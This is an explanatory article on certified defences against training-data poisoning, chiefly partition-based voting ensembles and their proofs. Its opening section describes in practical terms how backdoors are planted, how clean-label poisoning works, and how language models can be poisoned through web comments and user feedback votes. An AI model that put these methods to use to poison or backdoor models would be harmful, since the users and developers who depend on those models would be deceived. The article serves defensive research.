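# Majority-vote ensembles, differentially private training and input preprocessing as defences against data poisoning

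## Poisoned training data and how a defence is measured

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build an image classifier, an engineer collects thousands of pictures, labels each one, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can change that collection has some influence over what the model does. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The practice is older than modern neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

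Three families of defence aim to make a small amount of poisoned data nearly harmless, whether or not anyone finds it. One trains many models on separate data and takes a vote, one trains with differential privacy, and one transforms the inputs. Other defences search the data for bad examples and discard them, or inspect the finished model for damage.

### A backdoor from start to finish

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and their network without the backdoor classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly.

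For the attack, Gu and colleagues copied a random selection of training images, lit up pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave each copy the wrong label. A 0 with a bright corner was labelled "1", a 1 was labelled "2", and so on. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no clean image would contain the trigger by accident. They then added the copies to the original training set and trained the same network again.

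In a copy of a 7 labelled 8, the strokes point to 7 and only the bright corner predicts the label, so the model can learn to rely on the corner even though nothing in the training procedure singles it out. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) write in their survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, that such attacks work because the trigger is easy to learn and the mislabelled images contain little else that predicts their label.

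The poisoned network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary test digits, compared with 0.50% for the clean network. It gave the label the attacker wanted on more than 99% of test digits with the bright corner. An engineer who tested it only on clean held-out images would have had no reason to reject it.

The same method worked on photographs of US road signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

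This setting favoured the attacker, who ran the training and in some of the digit experiments had to adjust its settings before the attack worked. The attacker also used many poisoned examples, and Gu and colleagues present success with 10% of the training set poisoned as a low figure. Goldblum and colleagues cite work by Chen and others, also from 2017, in which the attack succeeded with far fewer poisoned examples and no access to training.

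### What the attacker controls

Attacks differ in which parts of the data the attacker can change, and a defence that works against one kind of access may fail against another.

| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | Inputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General poisoning | yes | yes | no |
| Label flipping | no | yes | no |
| Clean-label poisoning | yes | no | only if it plants a backdoor |
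| Backdoor | yes | usually | yes, to add the trigger |

In general poisoning, the broadest form, the attacker may insert any example, with any label, and delete existing ones. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, as a dishonest annotator could. The images or texts are unchanged, so they contain no odd-looking artefacts to notice, but NIST cautions that an attacker who wants to degrade the whole model this way may have to flip a large percentage of the labels. Changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs requires far fewer flipped labels.

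In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the training inputs because somebody else labels them. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and anti-virus software then labels it. One method slightly alters images of dogs, for example, until the network's internal representations of them are close to its representation of one particular cat photograph. The altered images still look like dogs and their labels look right, but a model trained on them tends to classify that cat as a dog.

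To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger. Backdoors can also be clean-label. Goldblum and colleagues describe one version in which the attacker distorts images of the target class until they are hard to recognise, then adds the trigger, so that the model is pushed to rely on the trigger. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than the backdoors Gu and colleagues built.

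### Web text and user feedback as ways in

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted under a web page would reach a language model's training data. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most such datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments in stored pages with poisoned ones and ran the usual processing. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection could make the real figure lower.

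An attacker who can poison the training data still has to change how the model behaves. Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poison. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then reduced the difference to 2.6 percentage points. This is reassuring for mild bias of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors that ordinary conversations never trigger. If the finding in the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) holds generally, a large corpus offers little protection by itself.

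Users can also poison a model through their feedback, because some companies retrain their models on users' upvotes and downvotes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user with no special access who asks the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood whenever it comes up. A few hundred such interactions were enough to plant invented facts and insecure coding patterns in models of 7 billion parameters, without noticeably lowering their scores on a general benchmark.

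In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began openly asking website owners to poison training data by feeding faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that it was unclear how many would join, or whether the companies could simply filter out the code.

### Measurements and proofs

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the digit reader gets right, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted. A useful defence lowers the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy much.

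An attack success rate only shows how well a defence works against the attacks that were tried. NIST reports that one group of researchers tested 13 published defences against manipulated test inputs and got around all of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Similarly, a poisoning defence that stops one trigger, such as a bright corner, may not stop a trigger its designers never tried.

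A certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated poisoning budget, which is the number of training examples that the attacker may insert, delete or alter. The proofs in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) hold even if the attacker knows the model's architecture, the dataset, the training settings and the order of training. If the defender's data are already poisoned, a certified prediction is still the one that the clean data would have produced, provided that the two datasets differ by no more than the budget.

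In the same paper, Ghitu and Wicker both proved certificates for language models that vote and ran practical backdoor attacks, whose success rate fell from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates cover all attacks up to their budget, while the measured drop applies only to the backdoors they ran.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof shows only that poison cannot change it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified at a given budget. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. If 700 of those 900 predictions are certified for a budget of at least three, 500 for at least nine and 200 for at least twenty, then certified accuracy at those budgets is 70%, 50% and 20%. The budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%, here nine, is the median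 certified robustness.

These figures are conservative for two reasons. Nine poisoned examples may be unable to change the prediction for an image that lacks a certificate at nine. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) also lets the attacker choose a new set of poisoned examples, up to the full number allowed, for each test image, whereas a real attacker must use one poisoned training set against all of them.

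The budget itself needs care, because papers count it differently. Levine and Feizi measure a general attack by the symmetric difference between the clean training set *T* and the poisoned set *U*, which is the number of examples that belong to one set but not the other:

$$|T \ominus U| = |T \setminus U| + |U \setminus T|$$

Each insertion or deletion counts as one change. Altering an image or its label counts as two, because it removes the old example and inserts a new one. A certificate for a budget of nine therefore covers nine inserted images but only four altered ones. Gu and colleagues added their poisoned copies and kept the originals, so each copy would count as one. If they had overwritten the originals, each poisoned image would have counted as two. For attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi count each flip as one, so these numbers can't be compared directly with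 the others.

"Certified" has also been used to describe a bound on average accuracy. Levine and Feizi point to a 2017 paper by Steinhardt and others that proved such a bound, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from similar distributions. This helps against an attacker who wants to ruin the model as a whole, but it does little to protect one particular file or face, because an attack that changes a single prediction in ten thousand barely changes the average. A certificate, as the term is used here, applies only to one exact input. Adding a trigger creates a different input, which needs its own certificate.

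### Three defences that do not look for the poison

Much of the survey by Goldblum and colleagues is about finding poisoned examples or repairing poisoned models. Both are easiest when the poison looks unusual, but attackers can make it look ordinary. Some have fooled anomaly detectors by placing their poisoned points close together. NIST also cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

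Voting, differential privacy and input preprocessing avoid that problem. The survey presents them together as ways to prevent poisoning from taking hold. They limit how much a few examples, or a small pattern, can influence the model, and they apply the limit to all the data because they cannot distinguish poisoned data from clean data. Clean examples lose influence too, which is usually why accuracy on clean data falls.

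In a majority-vote ensemble, the defender trains many base models on different portions of the data and returns the answer that most of them give. The standard scheme, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), divides the training set into non-overlapping partitions, so one inserted example can corrupt only one vote. This defence depends on poison being scarce. If an attacker scattered 6,000 poisoned images, equal to a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images, over 1,200 partitions, each partition would receive five on average and hardly any base model would be clean.

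Randomized smoothing is a method related to voting, in which the defender adds random noise to the data many times and predicts the most common answer. The defender can then use the vote shares to prove that small changes to the data would not alter that answer.

Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. It bounds how much one training example can change the probabilities of what a randomised training procedure outputs, which also bounds what an attacker can achieve with one example and, more loosely, with several. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient (the adjustment it would make to the model) to a maximum size at each training step, then adds random noise. A survey by Goldblum and colleagues cites experiments by Hong and others in which poisoned examples produced larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions,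 so clipping and noise reduced their effect. The measured protection was much stronger than the theory guarantees. The survey leaves open whether the attacks were too weak or the bounds too pessimistic.

Input preprocessing tries to disrupt the pattern, so the number of poisoned examples matters less. During training, the defender can use augmentation, which randomly transforms or mixes the images. For example, mixup blends two pictures, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. Once the model is in use, the defender can pass each input through a second network trained on clean data to compress and rebuild images. The rebuilt digit loses some detail, which may include the bright corner. This technique is called purification when the second network is a generative or denoising model. Most of the support for preprocessing is experimental. Goldblum and colleagues call strong augmentation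 highly effective and say that it does not reduce accuracy, but some of them co-wrote the papers they cite for this.

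## Training on separate parts of the data and counting votes

Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each model on a random sample of the whole dataset, so one poisoned example can affect several models. Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation so that each example helps train only one base model and can change at most one vote.

### Building the ensemble

The defender first chooses the number of partitions, *k*, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number. Levine and Feizi simply added up an image's pixel values. The procedure then has four steps:

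1. Hash every training example, divide the result by *k*, and use the remainder as the number of the example's partition.
2. Sort each partition by a fixed rule. For images, the pixel values will do, with the label added at the end.
3. Train one base model on each partition, with the partition's number as the random seed. The seed fixes every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the cropping of images.
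4. To classify an input, run all *k* base models and return the most common answer. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower class number.

The hash of an example must depend on that example alone. If the defender instead listed the training images and assigned them to the partitions in turn, an attacker who inserted one image near the top of the list would push every later image into the next partition, and nearly every base model would change. Shuffling the list first doesn't help, because the result of a shuffle depends on how many images there are. With a hash, inserting an image doesn't move the others. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, proved a more general version of the rule, in which the assignment may also depend on data that the defender knows to be clean, but not on any other example that an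 attacker could have changed.

Training must be deterministic because the guarantee relies on an untouched partition always producing the same base model. If the starting weights or the order of the examples varied between runs, a base model could change its answer without any poison, and the votes from one run could not be used to guarantee the result of another. Sorting the examples removes the effect of the order in which the files arrived, and a fixed random seed keeps the starting weights and any other random choices the same.

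Levine and Feizi also tried giving every base model the same seed. The guarantee still held, but clean accuracy was lower in every test of DPA, by half a percentage point on MNIST with 1,200 partitions, probably because the base models made the same mistakes as each other more often.

### The certificate and its proof

Suppose class $c$ wins the vote on some input with $n_c$ votes, and a rival class $c'$ gets $n_{c'}$. The certificate for that input is

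$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival has the lower class number, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The half-brackets mean rounding down. If an attacker inserts and deletes at most $\bar\rho$ training examples in total, the ensemble still returns $c$. The proof is short:

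1. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to one partition, so *r* changes alter at most *r* partitions.
2. An unaltered partition has the same examples in the same order, with the same seed, so it produces the same base model and the same vote. At most *r* votes change.
3. The winner loses at most *r* votes and any one rival gains at most *r*, so the winner's lead shrinks by at most 2*r*.
4. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as $n_c - r \geq n_{c'} + r + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$, which means that *r* is at most half of $n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$. The strongest rival gives the tightest limit, and since *r* is a whole number, the defender rounds down.

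For example, take 50 partitions and an input for which class 3 gets 31 votes and class 1 gets 12, with the other seven votes scattered. Class 1 has the lower number and wins ties, so one is added to its count and the certificate is (31 − 13) / 2 = 9. An attacker does the most damage by turning votes for class 3 into votes for class 1. After nine such changes, class 3 still leads by 22 to 21, but a tenth puts class 1 ahead by 22 to 21. The prediction therefore survives nine insertions or deletions, but only four replaced examples, since each replacement counts as two changes.

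The proof holds for any form of poison and any kind of base model. As with any certificate, though, an input with a trigger added needs a certificate of its own.

A sum of pixel values is easy to manipulate, and some researchers have worried that an attacker could use this to send poisoned examples to a chosen partition. The certificate would still hold, because the proof already covers the worst case, in which every poisoned example lands in a different partition and changes its vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, still recommend a better hash. They multiply each pixel by a random weight before adding, then keep the remainder after dividing the sum by a large prime. With two such sums per image, the chance that any two of 1.28 million images share a hash is about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. This hash makes it harder to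 target a partition, and the defender can sort images by hash, which is faster than comparing them pixel by pixel.

### First results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST and two harder datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. GTSRB has 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The base models used a compact image-recognition design from *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013).

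Comparing each ensemble with one model trained on all the data shows how much clean accuracy the ensemble loses. Lin, Chen and Yan reached 99.53% on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the fairest comparison is the 92.80% reported in Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, because Levine and Feizi took their training settings from that paper. For GTSRB, *MicronNet* (2018) reports 98.9%, but for a different small network, so that comparison is looser.

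| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Average base model | Ensemble | One model on all data | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 99.53% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 99.53% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 92.80% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 92.80% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | 92.80% | none |
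| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 98.9% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 98.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, voting makes up for very weak base models. With 3,000 partitions, the average base model misclassifies half of the digits, yet the ensemble classifies 93% correctly, because the right class only needs more votes than any other and the wrong votes are spread over nine digits. Levine and Feizi point out that if base models made their mistakes independently, an ensemble would be almost perfect whenever its base models were right more than half the time. The base models in the 50-partition CIFAR-10 ensemble are right more than half the time, but the ensemble reaches only 70% accuracy, so they must often be wrong about the same photographs.

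The guarantee is much stronger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. A budget of 448 changes is 0.75% of the MNIST training set, a substantial share but far below the 10% that the BadNets attack used. Few applications could accept the trade-off on CIFAR-10, where the defence lowers clean accuracy by about 23 percentage points and still leaves half of the test images without a correct prediction certified against ten changes to the 50,000 training images.

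### Choosing the number of partitions

The certificate is largest, at about *k*/2, when all *k* base models agree. More partitions raise this maximum but leave each base model with less training data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 raises the maximum from 25 to 125. But each base model then trains on 200 photographs instead of 1,000, the models agree less, and the median certificate falls from 9 to 5. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble is right on fewer than half of the test images even without an attack, so no median exists.

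A larger dataset does not necessarily allow many partitions, because the limit depends on how many examples the task requires relative to how many the defender has. Wang and Feizi tried DPA on a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. One model trained on all the data had an accuracy of 52.53%, which fell to 35.92% with three partitions and 18.29% with sixteen. The sixteen-partition ensemble can certify predictions against at most eight changes. Accuracy fell much less, from 97.03% to 83.17% with sixteen partitions, when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100.

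A practitioner can choose *k*, the number of partitions, by training single models on small fractions of the data and finding the smallest fraction that still gives acceptable accuracy. If a twentieth is enough, *k* can be about 20. The vote will usually add some accuracy, but the gain may not be as large as on MNIST. In the sixteen-partition ImageNet ensemble, it raised accuracy only from 10.93% to 18.29%. The trial runs take little time, since one of those sixteen base models trained in 0.2 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the full model.

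Training a whole ensemble need not take more computation than training one model, because each base model trains on only a fraction of the data. By Levine and Feizi's figures, 50 CIFAR-10 base models take about 75 minutes to train on one GPU. Training 1,000 takes five hours in total because each run has some fixed overhead, but the runs can go in parallel. Prediction takes more computation than with one model, since every input must pass through all *k* models. Wang and Feizi reduced this by dividing the width of each network's layers by the square root of *k*, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. Sixteen narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, less than the single model, but needed 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the single model.

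The trade-off may be unavoidable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, no defence with *N* training examples can tolerate more poisoned examples than some constant times *N*/*n*.

The reason can be seen in a case where the images already fall into perfectly separate groups, one for each class, and the model only has to learn each group's name. With ten groups, it needs roughly ten labelled examples. An attacker can make two groups indistinguishable by scrambling their labels, which affects about a tenth of the data. With 100 groups, the model needs ten times as many examples, and the attacker needs only a tenth as large a share of the data. Wang and colleagues proved the claim for this case, for pure memorisation and for classes that follow bell-shaped distributions,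 but the general claim is still a conjecture.

DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit if each partition holds just enough examples for the best available learning method. A larger certificate then requires a base model that learns from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard image augmentation with a stronger ready-made one. On CIFAR-10, the base models then needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defender could use twice as many partitions, and the certified budgets roughly doubled. On GTSRB, the budgets more than tripled. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, so better augmentation is the first thing to try when a DPA certificate is too small.

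An ensemble can also resist more poison than its certificate covers, because one bad example is often too few to change a base model's vote. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet tests, the trigger was a black square in the middle of the image. With 32 poisoned images and a square 16 pixels wide, the attack success rate was 70% on the single model and 23% on the sixteen-partition ensemble. With 384 poisoned images, it was at least 97% on both. A trigger of one black pixel was much harder to learn, and even with 3,843 poisoned images the success rate was only 2% on the ensemble, compared with 81% on the single model.

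Wang and Feizi explain that each base model sees the same proportion of poison as the single model but far fewer poisoned images in total, so it may memorise them without learning the trigger. An attacker can overcome this extra protection by using a trigger that is easy to learn.

### When only the labels are in doubt

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised variant, SS-DPA, is for defenders who trust the images but not their labels. Each base model may learn from all the images, but only from the labels in its own partition.

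The defender first trains a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of useful measurements, on the whole unlabelled dataset. For MNIST, Levine and Feizi used the method of Gidaris and colleagues, in which a network learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated. For the other datasets they used SimCLR, which learns to match two distorted copies of the same image. Each base model is a small classifier that takes these measurements as input and trains only on the labels in its own partition. The defender trains the extractor only once, so adding partitions takes little extra computation.

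When an attacker can only flip labels, the defender can sort the images and assign them to partitions in turn. Flipping labels does not change the order, and the partitions are equal in size. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, this method gave a median of 645 certified flips, compared with 606 when a hash assigned the images. The certificate formula is the same as before, and each flip counts as one change because the image stays in its partition whatever its label.

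On CIFAR-10 the difference from ordinary DPA is dramatic:

| Partitions | DPA base model | DPA ensemble | SS-DPA base model | SS-DPA ensemble | Median label flips certified by SS-DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

With 1,000 partitions, each base model has about five labelled photographs per class, which is far too few to learn what a ship or a frog looks like but often enough to label groups that the extractor has already separated. Gidaris and colleagues saw the same effect in a single network, where features learned from unlabelled images beat ordinary training once there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples per class, and the advantage grew as labels became scarcer. SS-DPA's accuracy is therefore only about four points below the single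 model's 92.80%, and part of the gap comes from the different network design. On GTSRB, 400 partitions gave 95.80% clean accuracy and a median of 176 flips. MNIST gained less because digits are easy enough to learn from 50 images.

Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, with one label per partition, on the simpler task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, then counted each label as one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. The classifier was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct prediction was certified against up to 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set.

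For label flipping, the usual certificate can also be much too cautious. It assumes that a single flip can change any base model's vote, which is plausible for a model trained on 50 labels but hardly for one trained on 5,000. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips it would take to change each base model's prediction to each of the other classes. They then find the smallest combination of flips that changes the ensemble's prediction. To make the calculation feasible, they mainly study infinitely wide neural networks. Training these networks to minimise squared error is mathematically equivalent to kernel regression, a much simpler method.

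This method certified a median of 219 flips with ten partitions of CIFAR-10 and 173 with 1,000 partitions. The standard certificate for ten partitions could never exceed five. On MNIST, the method certified 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

These results weaken the case for very large *k* but do not settle the question. They hold for base models with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. With weak regularisation, more partitions helped at first. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 ordinary linear classifiers, using the same pretrained features, had already reached a median of 392 flips. Their median was also stricter, because it covered the whole test set, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified images.

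### Mistakes that void the certificate

The proof holds only if changing one example alters only one partition and an unaltered partition always produces exactly the same base model. If the code breaks either condition, the ensemble still runs and the formula still gives a number, but that number is not a valid guarantee.

Image classifiers usually subtract an average pixel value and divide by a measure of spread. A defender can easily make the mistake of computing these statistics over the whole training set, where one inserted image shifts them slightly and so changes the data that every base model trains on. Levine and Feizi found this error in the training procedure they had adopted, and computed the statistics separately for each partition instead. Preprocessing steps that use only one image at a time are safe. One such step, evening out the lighting within each GTSRB photograph, raised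 clean accuracy with 50 partitions from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median from 20 to 23.

The same objection applies to anything else the defender fits to the pooled data, such as a text vocabulary or training settings tuned on untrusted examples. It also applies to a filter that discards examples that look unlike the rest, since one inserted example can change whether the filter discards many others.

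SS-DPA performs well with a shared feature extractor, but sharing is valid there only because the attacker cannot add or change images. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes an attack on the unlabelled data used for contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR. If an attacker can insert images, a single one may change the extractor and therefore every vote. The defender must then train the extractor on trusted data from elsewhere, or train a separate one inside each partition.

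Copies of the same image can also invalidate the certificate. If a defender saves five augmented versions of every image before hashing, they may go to five different partitions, and one poisoned original then alters five base models. Gosch and colleagues correct the certificate by multiplying the number of changes by the largest number of partitions that one change can alter. With five copies, a vote margin that would normally certify nine changes certifies only one. Augmenting during training, after the split, avoids the problem. In SS-DPA, identical images with different labels must go to the same partition. Levine and Feizi checked that their datasets contained no such images.

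Training can also vary between runs with a fixed seed, because certain GPU operations add numbers in an order that varies, and the rounding errors can grow until the resulting model is different. The defender can check for this by training the models for several partitions twice and confirming that the weights match exactly. The seed and the length of training must not depend on the size of the whole dataset, because one inserted example would then change every base model.

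## Getting a stronger guarantee from the same data

A correctly built DPA ensemble with 50 partitions still certifies half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs against only nine changes to the training set. A real attack would probably need more changes, because the DPA proof makes worst-case assumptions. It assumes that one poisoned example can change any base model's vote, always from the winner to the closest rival, and that the attacker can prepare new poison for every test input. A defender who replaces one of these assumptions with a calculation can often prove a stronger guarantee from the same data. The extra work ranges from counting the votes differently to doing 32 times as much training.

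### Random subsamples

Bagging has no fixed partitions. Each base model trains on *m* examples drawn at random from the *N* in the training set, and an example can turn up in several draws. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for this method. If an attacker replaces *r* training examples, a random draw misses all of them with probability $(1-r/N)^m$. The ensemble's answer stays the same as long as

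$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^m\right]$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the top two classes. The square bracket is the share of draws that contain poison. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason as in DPA, since a vote that leaves the winner can go to the rival. (The full formula also has a rounding term, which is negligible for datasets of this size.)

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 base models on MNIST, each on a random draw of 100 images. If an attacker replaces 100 of the 60,000 training images, about 15% of the draws contain at least one replacement, so a prediction is safe when the winner leads by more than 31 percentage points. The ensemble's certified accuracy against this attack was 91.1%. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), DPA with 1,200 partitions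 reached 86.45% against the same attack. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, and it also depends on the type of attack. For DPA, 100 replaced images count as 200 changes, and its certified accuracy against 100 inserted images was 92.11%.

Unlike DPA, bagging does not require reproducible training. Its certificate is about probabilities, so random seeds and GPU rounding errors do not invalidate it. However, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. It concerns the answer that would win among all possible draws, and since nobody can train a model on each draw, the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models and allow for sampling error.

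Jia and colleagues chose an allowance that makes all 10,000 test certificates correct together with 99.9% confidence. With this allowance, a class that wins 500 of the 1,000 votes counts as having a share of only about 41%. Training more models reduces the allowance, but certifying more inputs increases it, and Wang and colleagues object that an online service never knows how many inputs it will have to certify. They also report that on CIFAR-10, bagging certified fewer than 40% of test images at a budget of ten and fewer than 25% at 20, compared with 46% and 34% for DPA, whose certificates have no chance of error. DPA's advantage is clear for inserted images but doubtful for replaced ones, because ten replacements use up a DPA budget of 20.

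The size of the draws involves the same trade-off as the number of partitions in DPA. Larger draws improve clean accuracy, but certified accuracy then falls faster as the poisoning budget grows. Jia and colleagues improved the CIFAR-10 results considerably by training each base model on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The defender must then trust the pretrained network.

### Overlapping training sets

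Finite Aggregation, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, lets several base models share each example but keeps DPA's certainty. It has two settings, *k* and *d*:

1. Hash the training examples into *kd* small buckets.
2. Send each bucket to *d* of the *kd* base models by a fixed rule, so that every model receives *d* buckets.
3. Train the models and take a majority vote.

With *k* = 50 and *d* = 16, CIFAR-10 is split into 800 buckets of about 62 photographs each. Each of the 800 base models trains on 16 buckets, or 1,000 photographs, as many as with 50 ordinary partitions. One poisoned example reaches 16 of the 800 models, or one in fifty, which is also the same as with ordinary partitions.

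The improvement comes from looking at how those 16 models vote. Suppose ten vote for the winner, four for the rival and two for other classes. An attacker who corrupts all 16 can narrow the winner's lead by two votes for each of the ten and by one for each of the two that vote for other classes, 22 in total. The attacker gains nothing from the four that already vote for the rival. DPA's reasoning would allow for a loss of 32 votes. To certify a prediction, the defender calculates this figure for every bucket, sorts the buckets by it, and counts how many of the most damaging ones it takes to use up the lead.

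With *d* = 32, certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. The largest CIFAR-10 gain, from 46.44% to 50.31%, was at a budget of ten with *k* = 50. This raised the median certified robustness from nine changes to ten, but required 32 times as much training. At a budget of 20, the gain was only 0.57 points.

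### A run-off between the top two classes

A majority vote ignores every base model that chose neither of the top two classes. On CIFAR-10 that can be a large share of the ensemble. These models still carry information, because each one scores every class before picking the highest-scoring one. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round after the ordinary vote, in which each base model votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher.

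Seven base models classify a photograph of a cat. Three answer "cat", two "dog", one "frog" and one "horse". In a plain vote, an attacker who changes one "cat" vote to "dog" makes dog win by three to two, so the certificate is zero. If the "frog" and "horse" models both score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off between cat and dog by five to two, and still wins by four to three after one changed vote.

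That does not yet prove that the prediction survives one change, since an attacker has other ways to interfere:

- Two other classes could push cat out in the first round. One poisoned example cannot do this here if ties go to cat, but two can, by moving one "cat" vote to dog and another to horse.
- A different class could take dog's place in the run-off and then beat cat. One changed vote, from dog to horse, is enough to put horse in the run-off. Cat is safe from this only if it also beats horse by a sufficient margin.

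If cat would beat every other class by at least five to two, no single change can alter the answer, and the certificate rises from zero to one. In general, the defender computes the fewest changes each kind of attack needs and takes the minimum.

Pushing the winner out in the first round takes the most care to analyse, because the attacker has to divide the poison between two rivals. Suppose the winner leads them by *i* and *j* votes, with one added wherever the winner would also win a tie. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival cuts that lead by two and the other by one. The minimum number of changes therefore follows the rule

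$$D[i,j] = 1 + \min\left(D[i-1,\,j-2],\; D[i-2,\,j-1]\right)$$

until one of the leads is at most one, when half of the larger lead, rounded up, is enough. A computer can fill in the whole table of values quickly.

The run-off needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions, it raised certified accuracy at a budget of 40 from 18.99% to 23.16%. On MNIST at a budget of 500, it raised it from 32.42% to 37.15%. The gains are largest for large budgets. Clean accuracy falls slightly because some of the scores the run-off uses are unreliable.

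A reviewer of the paper suggested another improvement, which is to train several models on each partition with different random seeds and average their scores before voting. One poisoned example still reaches only one partition, so the certificate is unaffected. The averaging makes each partition's vote less dependent on chance. Rezaei and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50:

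| Method | Models to train | Certified accuracy at 5 changes | At 10 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, *d* = 16 | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 19.90% |
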